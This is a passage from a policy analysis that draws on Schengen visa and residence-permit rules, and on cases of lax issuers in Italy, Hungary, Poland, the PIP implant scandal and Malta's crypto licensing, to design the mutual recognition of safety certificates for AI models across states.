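Schengen takes much of this choice away from people who want a short-stay visa. Karim, a cousin of Salma's who lives in Rabat, cannot simply apply to the consulate with the lowest refusal rate. Article 5 of the Visa Code, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 810/2009* (2009), determines which state handles his application:

- if he is visiting one state, he applies to that state;
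- if he is visiting several, he applies to his main destination, judged by the number of days or the purpose of the stay;
- if no destination stands out, he applies to the state whose outer border he will cross first.

If Karim plans to spend three days in Paris and six in Rome for sightseeing, Italy decides his visa application. Separate trips within two months count together, so he cannot split the holiday to change which country decides. He normally has to apply at the consulate that covers the place where he legally lives. If he goes to the French consulate anyway, it must return his papers and fee and tell him which consulate is responsible. One state can also agree to decide applications for another, so the destination state does not always examine the visitor itself.

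The rule replaces the highest false-pass rate with an average weighted by where applicants really want to go, but it does not make any consulate stricter. If unsuitable applicants spread evenly over the three issuers in the example, 9 per cent of them get in. If 80 per cent want to visit the lenient issuer's country and 10 per cent want to visit each of the others, the figure is 16.7 per cent. In that case, though, much of the risk falls on the country that made the decision, which gives it a reason to improve.

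Applicants can evade the rule by lying about their plans. If Karim expects Italy to refuse him, he can book six refundable nights in Paris and travel to Rome once he has a French visa. In the Council of the European Union's *Visa shopping* (2025), the Danish presidency reported that this practice came up repeatedly in the previous year's reports on cooperation between consulates. AI tools have made these lies harder to detect because they can write convincing travel plans. The presidency did not estimate how many applicants lie this way. If half of the applicants in the evenly spread example evaded the rule and went to the lenient issuer, the figure would rise from 9 to 14.5 per cent.

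Shorter waits can also attract applicants. The presidency noted that more visa applicants now choose a consulate because it has appointments available. The same could happen with AI certificates if a strict issuer had a waiting list of eight months and a lenient one had none. A developer that wasn't looking for leniency might still use the lenient issuer to save time, so part of the remedy is to give strict issuers enough staff.

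Under the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), an online platform will determine the competent state from the planned number of days in each country and the first point of entry. Applicants will be able to name another state based on the main purpose of their trip, and officials will still verify the result. The platform should prevent honest mistakes, but it will do little against false itineraries because it will rely on what applicants enter.

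### Assigning AI developers to an issuer

States could base a similar rule for AI on the developer's place of establishment, the model's main market or a lottery.

It is easy to verify where a company is established, but companies can choose the place that suits them. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala warns that developers may move work to countries with looser rules, and recommends mutual recognition of core safety standards as part of the remedy. If registration decided who tested a model, a developer might only need to open a small office in the lenient issuer's country. States could require the main research staff to work there, which is harder to fake. But then American and Chinese issuers would assess most of the leading models, and each would often be judging companies that its own government wanted to succeed. A developer from outside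 the recognition area would have no issuer.

The closest equivalent to Karim's main destination is the main market, the country where the model has the most users. That country would do the testing, and it would have the most to lose from a mistake. Sales records are also harder to invent than a travel plan, but a new model has no sales record when testing matters most. States could forecast the main market from sales of the developer's previous model and reassign the file if the forecast turned out to be wrong. This would not work for a first-time developer, or for a model whose weights anyone can download. The main market might also have only 15 per cent of the users, in which case most of the risk would still fall on other countries.

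Assigning issuers by lot would prevent developers from choosing their own. A public body would draw an issuer for each application, and the developer would have to accept the result. If it could withdraw and apply again, it would do so until it got the lenient issuer. A single draw lowers the risk from 20 per cent under informed choice to the average of 9 per cent, which is still more than four times the strict issuer's rate.

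The states could draw two issuers and require both to approve. If the issuers made mistakes independently, 0.5 per cent of unsafe models would get in. If 1 per cent of unsafe models had a fault that no issuer could detect, about 1.3 per cent would get in, compared with 1.0 per cent if all three issuers had to approve, so two tests would protect nearly as well as three.

For models with dangerous abilities, assigning the issuer by lottery seems the best of these options, because the developers have the knowledge and money to get around a rule based on facts they control. But every issuer in the draw must be able to test any model, so states might have to start with only two or three issuers. For ordinary products such as hiring software, assigning the issuer by main market is probably good enough, and it lets issuers specialise in the uses and languages they know.

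### Arguments for letting developers choose

The calculation so far covers only unsafe models that get in. Strict issuers also refuse some safe models, and free choice gives the developers of those models another chance. Suppose the strict, moderate and lenient issuers wrongly refuse 30, 10 and 5 per cent of safe models, again independently. About 40 per cent of safe models stay out if all three issuers must approve, but only 0.15 per cent do if developers can try each issuer until one approves.

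If 90 of 100 models are safe and 10 are unsafe, free choice of issuer admits nearly all the safe ones and, on average, between two and three unsafe ones. Requiring every issuer's approval stops almost all the unsafe models but also keeps out 36 safe ones. That requirement is worthwhile only if admitting an unsafe model does at least 14 times as much harm as refusing a safe one. This is plausible for a model that could help shut down a power grid, but much less so for a chatbot that sometimes gives poor advice about refunds. States should therefore require several approvals only for models with the most dangerous abilities.

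Developers of safe models also need a way to correct a mistaken refusal. Under the Visa Code, an earlier refusal does not automatically lead to another, but officials must consider all the available information when they assess the new application. An AI regime could let a refused developer appeal to a second issuer, chosen at random and given the first issuer's file. This would let in some unsafe models, though fewer than if the developer could choose the second issuer and hide the first result.

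Reputation might also reward strict issuers. Lerner and Tirole found that regulation could not improve on private choices when a standard was mildly attractive, and that partial regulation made matters worse when the standard was very attractive. Something similar could happen with AI where buyers bear the consequences. A bank that would lose money if a model gave its customers wrong figures has reason to ask who certified the model, so certificates should name the issuer prominently.

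But reputations based on accidents develop slowly. If each issuer received five unsafe models a year, the lenient issuer would approve about one a year, the moderate issuer about one every four years, and the strict issuer about one every ten. Some of those models would cause no traceable harm. Customers might therefore need several years to tell the issuers apart, while developers could do so after a few applications.

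Customers would learn faster if issuers published their refusals, but issuers that compete for business have reasons to keep them secret. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) explains that applicants want to avoid the stigma of rejection, and certifiers accommodate them by not disclosing refusals. Secrecy can also increase a certifier's market power, because it adds to the stigma of holding a certificate from a lower tier. If only one issuer published its refusals, it might lose applicants to the others, so states would probably have to require all issuers to publish.

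The shortage of expert testers remains a strong reason for recognition. A country with no testers and no other controls lets in every unsafe model. If it joins the area with three issuers, it lets in at most 25.5 per cent of them, although the strict issuer's country becomes much less safe. But the country without testers could reduce its own figure to 2 per cent by recognising the strict issuer alone. Pooling expertise is therefore a reason to recognise good issuers, and it does not require a free choice among all of them.

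Pooling has its own incentive problem, because each country would prefer another to pay for the laboratory. One excellent test that everyone can use is a best-shot good, the kind for which Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted the most free riding. The countries that relied on the laboratory would need to agree on how much each would contribute, for instance in proportion to their use of certified models.

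## What happened when an issuer was lax

Several real issuers have been lax. Italy gave residence permits to thousands of Tunisians in 2011 and expected many of them to move on to France. Hungary opened a work permit to Russians and Belarusians in 2024, during Russia's war against Ukraine. In Poland, a minister's aide took money to help people get visas. Two other cases resemble AI certification more closely because they involve companies, which can choose their assessor or the country where they apply. A German assessor certified the maker of defective breast implants, and the EU's financial markets authority criticised Malta for licensing a crypto business while known problems remained unresolved.

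### Italy's permits for Tunisians

After the Tunisian revolution of January 2011, many people crossed the sea to Italy. On 5 April the Italian government offered a free six-month residence permit, on humanitarian grounds, to North Africans who had arrived since 1 January. *A Race against Solidarity* (Carrera, Guild and colleagues, 2011) explains that the decree excluded people whom the authorities considered dangerous or had ordered to leave before that date. Italian police also gave travel documents to people who had none. The Local reported that 25,000 Tunisians had these papers, while EUbusiness' *France within rights to control Italy trains* reported more than 20,000 migrants.

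Italy's interior minister told parliament that the permits were for migrants who had said they wanted to go to another EU country. The decree itself mentioned their right to travel, and Carrera and colleagues concluded that its main purpose was to encourage them to leave. One safeguard in Salma's case is that Portugal has a reason to choose its residents carefully, since they will live there. That safeguard was missing in Italy's case because Italy hoped the permit holders would live elsewhere.

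On 6 April France told its police to check that holders of foreign permits had valid travel documents and enough money, and to send back those who did not. Over the next few weeks it returned hundreds of people to Italy. On 17 April it stopped trains from the Italian border town of Ventimiglia for a few hours, citing a threat to public order from a planned demonstration. The interior ministers of Germany, Austria and Belgium threatened their own border checks, and the Dutch prime minister said that any Tunisian who arrived under the Italian scheme would have to leave the Netherlands.

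The two governments disagreed about what the permits allowed. Cecilia Malmström, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, wrote to Italy that the permits did not automatically give holders free movement, according to Migrants at Sea's *Malmström Tells Italy that Temporary Residence Permits Do Not Allow Free Movement* (2011). France agreed that holders still had to meet the entry conditions, including having enough money. Carrera and colleagues objected that officers are supposed to check those conditions at the outer border, and that France would be bringing back the controls Schengen had abolished if it checked them systematically at the Italian border. *Schengen area under pressure*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, called the legal nature of the permits a grey zone. Holders could travel, subject to limited checks, if these were ordinary residence permits, but France could send them back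 if the permits were purely humanitarian.

Malmström closed the matter in July with a statement, reprinted in Europa Penale's *Schengen e questione tunisini* (2011). She found that both countries had formally complied with EU law, but regretted that "the spirit of the Schengen rules has not been fully respected". No Schengen rule specified when a state could give travel documents to migrants who lacked their own, and she thought EU guidelines would help.

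Nobody seems to know how many permit holders left Italy. EPC mentions some 3,500 Tunisians arriving in France but does not say how many had the permits. The European Commission (2012) acknowledged that it had little information about people moving between Schengen states without a right to stay. In October 2011, 21 states recorded suspected cases for a week, but France and Italy did not take part. Statewatch's *Italy* reports that Italy renewed thousands of the permits for a second time in May 2012, so many holders evidently still relied on Italian papers a year later. Malmström reported no security incident. The main effect on France was having to deal with people whom Italy had decided to let in.

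### Hungary's National Card

In July 2024 Hungary extended its National Card, a permit for foreign workers, to citizens of Russia and Belarus. Euronews (2024) reported that the card lasts two years, can be renewed for three more and can lead to permanent residence. Because it is a residence permit, holders can make short trips to other Schengen states.

Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, wrote to Budapest on 1 August to ask about the security risk. Two weeks later, Nordic-Baltic Ministers' *The decision of Hungary to extend the system of national cards* (2024), a letter to Johansson, expressed concern and referred to Russian sabotage and violence in Schengen countries. Hungary replied that it needed workers, that the scheme complied with EU law and that applicants faced the same visa requirements as before. Johansson was not satisfied, and ABC News' *The EU wants answers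 from Hungary about work visas* quotes her view that the economic gains seemed "disproportionate to the potential security impact".

In early September Johansson told the European Parliament that her officials had not found a breach of EU law and that she planned no legal action, at least until they had finished their assessment (Euronews, 2024). She had sent Hungary a second letter with a deadline of 11 September. *Hungary holds firm on facilitated visas for Russians and Belarusians* (De La Feld, 2024) reported the day after the deadline that Hungary had not answered. Lawyers were already debating whether Hungary could lose its place in Schengen, which Verfassungsblog's *Could Hungary be suspended from Schengen?* (2024) discussed in August.

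Very few people had so far received the card under the new rules. Paulic's *Work permits for Russian and Belarusian citizens* cites Hungary's figures of ten permits for Russians and four for Belarusians since July. Hungary also pointed out that Germany and Poland had been the main issuers of residence permits to these two nationalities since 2020. Meanwhile, Schengen states issued 575,000 short-stay visas to Russians in 2024 and 632,000 in 2025, when they refused only 6.3 per cent of applicants, according to European Pravda's *EU countries issued 10% more Schengen visas to Russians in 2025* (2026). DW's *Hungary eases Schengen restrictions for Russian workers* noted that a Russian spy would not need a Hungarian card to get into the EU.

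This is a strong but incomplete argument against the claim that the card created a large new danger. A tourist can stay at most 90 days in any 180, while a cardholder can settle in Hungary for years, find a job and build up contacts. The figure of fourteen also covers only about the first two months. Still, there were hardly any cardholders when the critics warned about what they might do.

A government that objects to a lenient AI issuer should make the comparison DW made. One more model with a weak certificate may add little risk if Canada already lets people use dozens of untested models, but it could matter a great deal if Canada keeps out everything without a certificate.

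### Poland's visas

The Polish case is much larger and involves several kinds of failure. It became public in September 2023, shortly before an election that the governing party, Law and Justice, lost. The most useful account is *Poor supervision of consular activity*, a summary by Poland's state audit office, NIK. Polish consulates issued almost 6.2 million visas from 2018 to 2023, about 80 per cent of them national visas rather than Schengen short-stay visas.

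Polish consulates issued more than 1,000 visas in breach of Poland's law on foreigners. They also issued more than 95,500 visas under Poland.Business Harbour, a programme meant to attract IT specialists, at first from Belarus and later from other countries, including Russia. Participants could get a one-year visa without a work permit. The programme had no written rules, and no government decision had established it. Of its visas, 419 went to people who did not meet the programme's own terms. More than 1,800 went to Russians after 1 March 2022, although Poland had by then restricted visas for them.

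The foreign ministry also made it harder for consuls to do their job. It set minimum numbers of applications for them to process but didn't give them enough staff. In May 2021 it told them not to check whether applicants for work visas had the right qualifications, because another authority was responsible for that. The auditors could not establish whether nearly 17,000 student visas were properly issued, partly because of gaps in the computer records.

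Long waits gave applicants a reason to pay for help. Prosecutors say that an aide to the deputy foreign minister passed on the names of at least 607 foreigners, of whom at least 358 got visas. According to TVP Info, the Polish public broadcaster's news site, the aide received between 2,000 and well over 10,000 zloty for each visa. The ministry then asked consulates to take the applications out of turn, and in some cases its requests also influenced the decision. ABC News' *Poland tightens visa rules as probe confirms previous government's cash-for-visas scandal* describes one group of applicants, a supposed Bollywood film crew, as dozens of Indian farmers.

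NIK sent prosecutors four reports on a total of 11 officials. According to NIK, one report concerned a visit to the consulate in Mumbai in early 2023 that was meant to persuade the consul to approve applicants who were appealing. By the end of 2025 prosecutors had charged ten people in two groups. In the first group of six, five admitted paying or promising money to the aide, and two agreed to ten months in prison. The second group was the aide, the former deputy minister and two former heads of the consular department. Notes from Poland (2025) reports that the aide pleaded guilty and the others denied the charges. Prosecutors do not accuse the former deputy minister of taking money.

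A separate case suggests the problem extended beyond consulates. *Dwa lata więzienia za korupcję. Są we Wrocławiu wydał wyrok* (Gnioska, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a court in Wrocław convicted two former provincial officials of unlawfully legalising foreigners' stays in Poland, with sentences of up to two years. They could still appeal.

Estimates of the number of improperly issued visas range from zero to hundreds of thousands. A Law and Justice member of parliament said that a parliamentary inquiry had not shown "a single visa issued illegally" (Notes from Poland, 2024). The headline of Polskie Radio's *Poland's visa scandal* (2024) referred to 366,000 improperly issued permits, but that is the number of visas issued to citizens of Muslim and African countries, about 6 per cent of the total, and most of those people may have been entitled to them. NIK's figures are more useful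 because they show what was wrong with each group of visas.

The 1,000 unlawful visas are about 0.02 per cent of the total, and the Business Harbour visas are about 1.5 per cent. Neither figure is a false-pass rate, which can't be calculated because NIK's summary does not give the number of applicants who should have been refused. If that number were 5,000, 1,000 wrongful approvals would mean a false-pass rate of 20 per cent, regardless of how many good applicants there were.

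Germany bore at least some of the effects. The ministry had helped a recruitment agency whose parent group brought in 4,250 visa holders. The ministry kept working with the group even though it knew that some recruits had applied for asylum in Germany instead of taking up their jobs in Poland. NIK's summary does not include the number who did so. When the scandal broke, the German government and the European Commission asked Poland for an explanation. Germany introduced checks at the Polish border the following month, but its main concern was people smuggling, so the checks are weak evidence of harm from these visas. Poland tightened its own visa rules in October 2024.

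The ministry's defence in 2023 also shows how official figures can hide a lenient issuer. It said that Poland ranked only fifteenth in the EU for Schengen visas, with about 39,000 in 2021 and 73,000 in 2022. NIK replied that this left out permits under national rules, of which Poland had granted more than any other EU country. Poland issued more than 967,000 first permits in 2021, about a third of the EU total. Holders of these permits could also travel in the Schengen area. An AI regime could miss a lenient issuer in the same way if it counted full certificates but not the temporary or restricted approvals that other states also accepted.

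### Comparing refusal rates

The European Commission publishes visa figures for each consulate, which might help identify a lenient issuer before there is a scandal. Its *Short-stay visas issued by Schengen countries* (2024) links to annual data going back to 2009. The most recent figures, for 2025, differ sharply between states even when applicants come from the same country.

Germany refused 10.5 per cent of about 153,000 applications made in India, while Greece issued no visa in 33 per cent of about 41,000, according to LatestLY's *1 in 6 Indians Denied Schengen Visa in 2025* (2026). The Netherlands and Austria were in between, at 20.6 and 21.6 per cent. Business Today's *Schengen nations with worst approval rates in 2025* (2026) gives 31.7 per cent for Malta and 37 per cent for Bulgaria. New India Abroad's *Belgium, Denmark post strongest Schengen visa approval rates for Indians* gives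 Slovenia the highest rate, 46.9 per cent, but notes that many of the states with high rates handle few Indian applications. Some applications end in neither a visa nor a refusal, and the newspapers do not all count these the same way, but this explains only a few percentage points of the differences.

These countries apply the same Visa Code, so the gap could mean that German consulates are three times as lenient as Greek ones, or that different people apply to them. Under the main-destination rule, an engineer visiting a factory in Stuttgart applies to Germany, and a family planning a beach holiday in Greece applies to Greece. The engineer may have an employer's letter and a record of earlier trips, while the family may be travelling abroad for the first time.

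Differences between applicants could by themselves produce the gap between Germany's and Greece's refusal rates. Suppose that both countries refuse 5 per cent of applicants with strong files and 40 per cent of those with weak files. If 16 per cent of Germany's applicants and 80 per cent of Greece's have weak files, Germany refuses about 10.5 per cent overall and Greece refuses 33 per cent, matching the real figures. Such a large difference between their applicants is unlikely, so consular practice probably explains some of the gap, but the published rates cannot show how much.

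A consulate with a high refusal rate may still be careless. It could refuse half of its honest applicants and still let in most of the dishonest ones. The best test would be to give the same files to German and Greek officers and compare their decisions. Canada and Singapore would need similar blind retests for AI models.

The figures also cover only short-stay visas. Italy's permits, Hungary's card and most of Poland's visas were national documents issued under national rules, so they would not appear in these statistics. A state that writes its own criteria can become more lenient without breaking any common rule. The three cases fit this theory, but they are too few to prove that national criteria cause more trouble than common ones.

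### Breast implants and their assessor

Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, was a French company whose breast implants were implanted in several hundred thousand women around the world. For about a decade it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. In 2013 a French court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison.

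PIP needed a notified body's certificate to sell the implants in the EU, and it chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company, to issue it. TÜV Rheinland approved the implants' design file and PIP's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, but never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud.

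The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. An assessor could therefore do everything the rules normally required and still fail for years to notice that a manufacturer was using the wrong silicone. A Paris appeal court nevertheless held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

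The physical harm is well established but was more limited than many women feared. PIP implants ruptured more often than other brands, and thousands of women had them removed. An EU scientific committee did not find convincing evidence that the implants caused more cancer or other serious disease. Women in other EU countries were also harmed, because they had relied on a German body's assessment of a French factory.

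The EU responded by checking the assessors more closely. From 2013, experts from the Commission and other member states joined the national authority in examining notified bodies for medical devices, and the bodies began making unannounced visits to factories. A 2017 regulation required all the bodies to reapply for designation under stricter rules. There had been about 80 bodies at the time of the scandal, and by 2025 about 50 had been designated under the new regulation. The reform probably caused much of this fall, but Brexit removed the British bodies and some others left for business reasons.

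Fewer bodies also meant longer queues. In 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers several more years to get new certificates, partly because the remaining bodies could not process applications in time. An AI regime that expels weak issuers will have the same problem unless it expands the good ones first. Long queues also tempt applicants to pay for a quicker decision, as happened at Poland's consulates.

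PIP's method would be easy to copy in AI. A developer could submit a carefully filtered version of Heron for testing and sell a cheaper version without the filter. A review of the developer's documents would not reveal this, just as TÜV Rheinland's announced visits did not reveal PIP's industrial silicone. The certifier would have to run unannounced tests on the service customers use.

### Malta's crypto licences

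Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), a crypto company licensed in one member state can serve customers in all of them. Malta had regulated the industry since 2018 and was among the first to issue the new licences. By mid-2025 it had approved a handful of companies, including some large international exchanges. National authorities apply common rules, so the system resembles the AI Act's system of notified bodies, except that the issuers are public.

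The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reviewed Malta's work and published its findings on 10 July 2025. According to Business Now, a Maltese business site, Malta fully met expectations on staff and resources and largely met them on supervision, but only partially met them on authorisation, because several "material issues" were unresolved when it granted a licence. Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation* reports that the reviewers could not understand why the regulator had not used the application process to make the company fix its main problems first.

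The regulator presented the result more favourably, welcoming the review as confirmation that it was "largely meeting expectations" overall (MFSA, 2025). The review partly supports this, but its weakest rating was for the licensing decision, which matters most to other countries. Malta can continue to correct a company after licensing it, but by then the company may already have customers in France.

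CoinGeek's *EU regulatory review criticizes Malta MiCA licensing process* reports that, before the review came out, an unnamed senior official had asked how one of the EU's smallest countries could approve so many licences so quickly with a small staff. ESMA found that Malta had enough staff but had not taken enough time. In September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian regulators called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto companies directly, because national authorities were applying the rules differently. They did not single out Malta, but the French regulator said that it might refuse to accept some licences from other member states.

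ESMA criticised unfinished checks rather than losses to customers, and the evidence does not show that companies chose Malta because it was lenient. They may also have gone there for its experience, its use of English or a quick answer. Speed is a legitimate advantage if the checks are complete. A certifier might take three weeks to test Heron because it has good equipment, or because it has left the cyberattack test until after launch. The two might look the same from outside, so a certificate should list any problems that were still open when it was issued.

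### Three failures and their remedies

These cases involve corruption, lawful leniency and lack of competence. A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing about the others.

| Failure | Clearest example | What would help with an AI issuer | What would help little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Payments for help with Polish visas | Records of all outside contact about a file, random assignment of staff, prosecution | A stricter common test |
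| Lawful leniency | Italy's permits and Hungary's card | Common minimum criteria, or a right to refuse recognition | Checking whether the issuer obeys its own law |
| Lack of competence | Missed fraud at PIP | Better methods, unannounced tests, joint assessments with other issuers | Criminal penalties for officials |

Corruption can make even a strict issuer dangerous. If one in ten developers of unsafe models can get a certificate through bribery, and the other nine still face a test with a false-pass rate of 2 per cent, the overall rate is (0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 100%) = 11.8 per cent. A blind retest might miss this, because the coordinator's sample models would come without a bribe and the issuer would test them properly. Repeating the test on models the issuer had already certified would be more likely to reveal the problem.

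Lawful leniency is harder to deal with because there may be no breach to punish. The Commission found no breach by Italy, and its initial assessment found none by Hungary. The other states could have agreed on common criteria for humanitarian or work permits, but each would have given up some control over who lives in its country. For AI certificates, states could let an issuer apply its own criteria at home but require common criteria for any certificate that other states must accept. Singapore could then approve a risky model for its own market without forcing Canada to accept it.

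The PIP case fits the third category only roughly. TÜV Rheinland had competent staff, but its methods were inadequate against a company determined to deceive it. Malta also had enough people and expertise, but it was not diligent. In both cases, training would have helped less than a rule specifying which checks the assessor must complete before or after approval.

Poland had all three problems, and they made one another worse. The consulates were short of staff, so applicants had to wait, which made it profitable for the aide to sell faster decisions. Business Harbour was lenient by policy, although NIK found that it had no legal basis. Prosecuting the aide alone would have left the queues for someone else to exploit.

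### How much harm was shown

PIP is the only one of the five cases with well-documented physical injuries. In Italy's case, people moved on to France and the two countries disrupted each other's border traffic, but nobody showed how many of the travellers held the new permits. Some people with Polish visas claimed asylum in Germany, which shifted some of the burden to Germany but didn't necessarily make anyone less safe. For Hungary and Malta, the published objections were mostly about what might happen.

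Other governments reacted before there was proof of harm. France issued its instructions the day after the Italian decree, and the Commission questioned Hungary when Hungary had issued at most a few cards. Reacting this early can be sensible if the possible damage is severe and hard to reverse. But if any member of an AI regime could block certificates on suspicion alone, companies would have little reason to rely on them, so members would need to agree beforehand on what evidence justified a temporary block.

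The lack of proven harm is only modestly reassuring. Poland had no reliable record of how many visa holders actually arrived, and France and Italy were missing from the 2011 count. Even with PIP, years passed before anyone connected the ruptures with the silicone. A cyberattack carried out with an AI model's help might leave no sign of which model the attacker used.

These five cases are also well known because somebody complained, investigated or went to court, so they cannot show how often issuers are lax. Hundreds of consulates, regulators and notified bodies make decisions every day without attracting attention. Most of them may be careful, but others may be as lax as the Polish consulates and have escaped an audit.

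A random audit of every issuer would avoid this bias, but it would have to be large. If about 1,000 of Poland's 6.2 million visas were unlawful, a random sample of 1,000 visas would have had about a 15 per cent chance of including at least one. Auditors would do better to combine a random sample with closer checks where these failures began: special programmes, files processed out of turn, and approvals granted despite unresolved problems.

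## Shared alerts, prior consultation and withdrawal of certificates

Schengen states use alerts in the SIS to warn one another about people they have already found reason to exclude, though they cannot prevent every lax decision by a partner. Each state has a SIRENE bureau, open day and night, whose staff exchange the details behind an alert. Recognition is easier for Austria to accept because it can tell Portugal about a problem before Portugal decides, even though it cannot overrule the decision.

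### When an applicant has an alert

Suppose Salma's cousin Karim once worked in Vienna without permission. Austria sent him back to Morocco, banned him from returning and entered an alert to refuse him entry. He now has a job offer in Lisbon and applies for a Portuguese long-stay visa. Portuguese officials search the SIS and find at least his surname and date of birth, the reason for the alert, a reference to the Austrian decision and the action to take if he appears.

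Before the current system began, Portugal would have followed Article 25 of the 1990 convention, as amended by *Regulation (EU) No 265/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010). It would have had to consult Austria and take account of its interests, and could have granted the visa "for substantive reasons only", notably on humanitarian grounds or because of international commitments. A job offer alone would probably not have been enough. The article set no deadline for Austria's reply.

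The current rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1861 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018). Under Article 27, the case now goes like this:

1. Portugal consults Austria before it decides.
2. Austria has ten calendar days to reply. If it misses the deadline, its silence counts as having no objection.
3. Portugal considers Austria's reasons, and any threat Karim may pose in any member state.
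4. Portugal makes the final decision and tells Austria.
5. If Portugal grants the visa, Austria must delete the alert.

Article 27 omits the 2010 text's phrase about substantive reasons, so Portugal seems to have more freedom than before. Austria also can no longer delay the case by failing to answer.

The ten-day rule depends on well-staffed offices. The European Commission's *2026 State of Schengen Report* (2026) lists 23 states with staff shortages in their SIRENE bureaux, their national SIS offices or their contact points for police information. If an Austrian bureau overlooks Portugal's message in a busy week, it loses its chance to object. States must report missed deadlines every year to eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the database. These reports should at least show where this happens.

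Deleting the alert spares Karim from holding a valid visa while a database lists him as someone to turn away. But a French officer who later searches the SIS will not find Austria's warning. An AI register could instead mark an old alert as closed and keep it on file, because a model has no privacy to protect and its developer's commercial interest in a clean record is weaker than Karim's interest in travelling.

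### When the person already has a permit

A state may also want to enter an alert against somebody who already has a permit from another state. The regulation has separate articles for this, depending on when the conflict is discovered.

| Situation | Who contacts whom | Time for Portugal or Austria to reply | If there is no reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal is considering a permit for someone with an Austrian alert (Article 27) | Portugal consults Austria | Austria has 10 days | Austria has no objection |
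| Austria is considering an alert against a Portuguese permit holder (Article 28) | Austria consults Portugal | Portugal has 14 days, or up to 26 with an extension | The article does not specify |
| Austria has already entered the alert (Article 29) | Austria consults Portugal | The same | The article does not specify |
| France finds the Austrian alert when it checks the permit holder (Article 30) | France tells Austria, which consults Portugal | The same | The article does not specify |

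In the last three situations, Portugal must consider whether Austria's reasons justify withdrawing the permit. If Portugal keeps the permit, Austria must not enter the alert, or must delete it at once if it has already entered it. In the French case, France decides for itself under the ordinary border rules whether to let the person in.

The gap in the last column matters because states sometimes fail to answer. The leading case concerns a Nigerian man, identified as E, who had lived in Spain for 14 years and had family there. In January 2014 a Finnish court sentenced him to five years in prison for drug offences, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (cinquième chambre)* (2018), the French text of the judgment. A year later Finland ordered his return to Nigeria, banned him from the whole Schengen area, and asked Spain whether it would withdraw his residence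 permit.

Spain did not reply. Finland asked again in June 2016, and Spain requested a copy of the criminal judgment. Finland sent it, then wrote twice more without result. When the Court ruled in January 2018, almost three years had passed since the first request, and E's permit had less than four weeks left.

The Court held that Finland could send E to Nigeria while the consultation was still open, provided he was a real and present threat. His conviction was not enough to prove this. E could afterwards use his Spanish permit to go to Spain. Spain had to answer within a reasonable time and had plainly failed to. Once that time had passed, Finland had to withdraw its alert for the Schengen area, though it could put E on its own national list. The Court also held that E could rely on these rules before a Finnish court, even though they concern dealings between governments.

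Guild and Peers (2018), in *The EU Court of Justice rules on the Schengen Conundrum*, read the ruling as putting the permit ahead of the entry ban. They also noted that the law then under discussion would set a deadline for replies without saying what happens if a state misses it. The final text has the same gap, so the Court's answer in E's case probably still requires the alert to be withdrawn if the deadline passes and the permit is still valid. Such conflicts have continued. In Case C-752/22, an Advocate General of the Court considered another Finnish ban on a person with a valid permit from a different member state.

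Spain's silence therefore had the same effect on the alert as a decision to keep the permit. This rule is defensible for people, because otherwise E could have lost his home of 14 years when an official failed to answer a letter. It would be a poor rule for dangerous AI models. If Canada found a serious fault in Heron and Singapore did not respond, a suspension would cost the developer some sales, but users and others might suffer much more without one. In an AI regime, a well-supported suspension should last until the issuing state examines the evidence and answers, which Singapore could do at any time.

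### Objections before a short-stay visa

Article 22 of the Visa Code requires the state handling a short-stay application to consult other states about some applicants, even if there is no alert. This prior consultation procedure gives the other states more power than the SIS procedure does, because an objection leads to a refusal.

In two cases that the Court of Justice decided together in November 2020, the Netherlands had refused visas to an Egyptian, R.N.N.S., and a Syrian, K.A., because another member state had objected. The Dutch authorities did not tell either applicant which state had objected or why. This made the refusals hard to challenge, because the applicants did not know what they had to disprove.

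The Migration Law Clinic's *CJEU Judgment Visa Consultation and the Right to an Effective Remedy* (2020) explains the ruling. The refusing state must identify the objecting state, the specific ground for refusal and, where appropriate, the essence of the reasons. It must also name an authority the applicant can contact to find out how to challenge the objection in the other state. But Dutch courts may not examine whether the objection was justified. The clinic had written an expert opinion supporting the applicants' right to this information, and the Court largely agreed.

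An applicant may therefore have to bring a case in a country he never asked to visit, perhaps in a language he does not speak. An AI company could manage this more easily, because it can hire lawyers in both countries. If Singapore refused Heron because Canada had objected, Singapore should tell the developer about the objection and the main reason for it. A Canadian body with technical expertise should then be able to review the objection.

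### What the Visa Information System adds

The SIS records bans, but not every ordinary visa refusal. The Visa Information System (VIS) records refusals of short-stay visas. If France refuses Karim a tourist visa in March and he applies to Italy in May, the Italian consulate must check the VIS for earlier applications to any member state and link the two files. *Regulation (EC) No 767/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) lists the applications and decisions that the VIS covers, including decisions to issue, refuse, annul, revoke or extend a visa. One purpose of the system is to stop applicants from getting around the rules on which state is responsible for examining their applications.

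Long-stay visas and residence permits are still missing from this record. A reform, Regulation 2021/1134, will add both. Officials will then be able to see whether an applicant for a Portuguese work visa has applied for a German one, and border officers will be able to check a permit against the central record. The reform would have helped in most of the cases of lax national permits, but other states would have learned only that Italy or Poland had issued a document, not whether it should have done so.

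The expanded system had not started by late 2026. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), it can start only after the Commission has adopted twelve sets of detailed rules, eu-LISA has completed its tests, and the member states have made their preparations. By November 2024 the Commission had adopted seven of the twelve. Ministers first planned to launch the system in autumn 2026, then postponed it to 2027 because the Entry/Exit System was late. A June 2026 consolidated text of the VIS regulation mentions long-stay visas and permits in its title, but its main provisions on recording applications still cover only short-stay visas.

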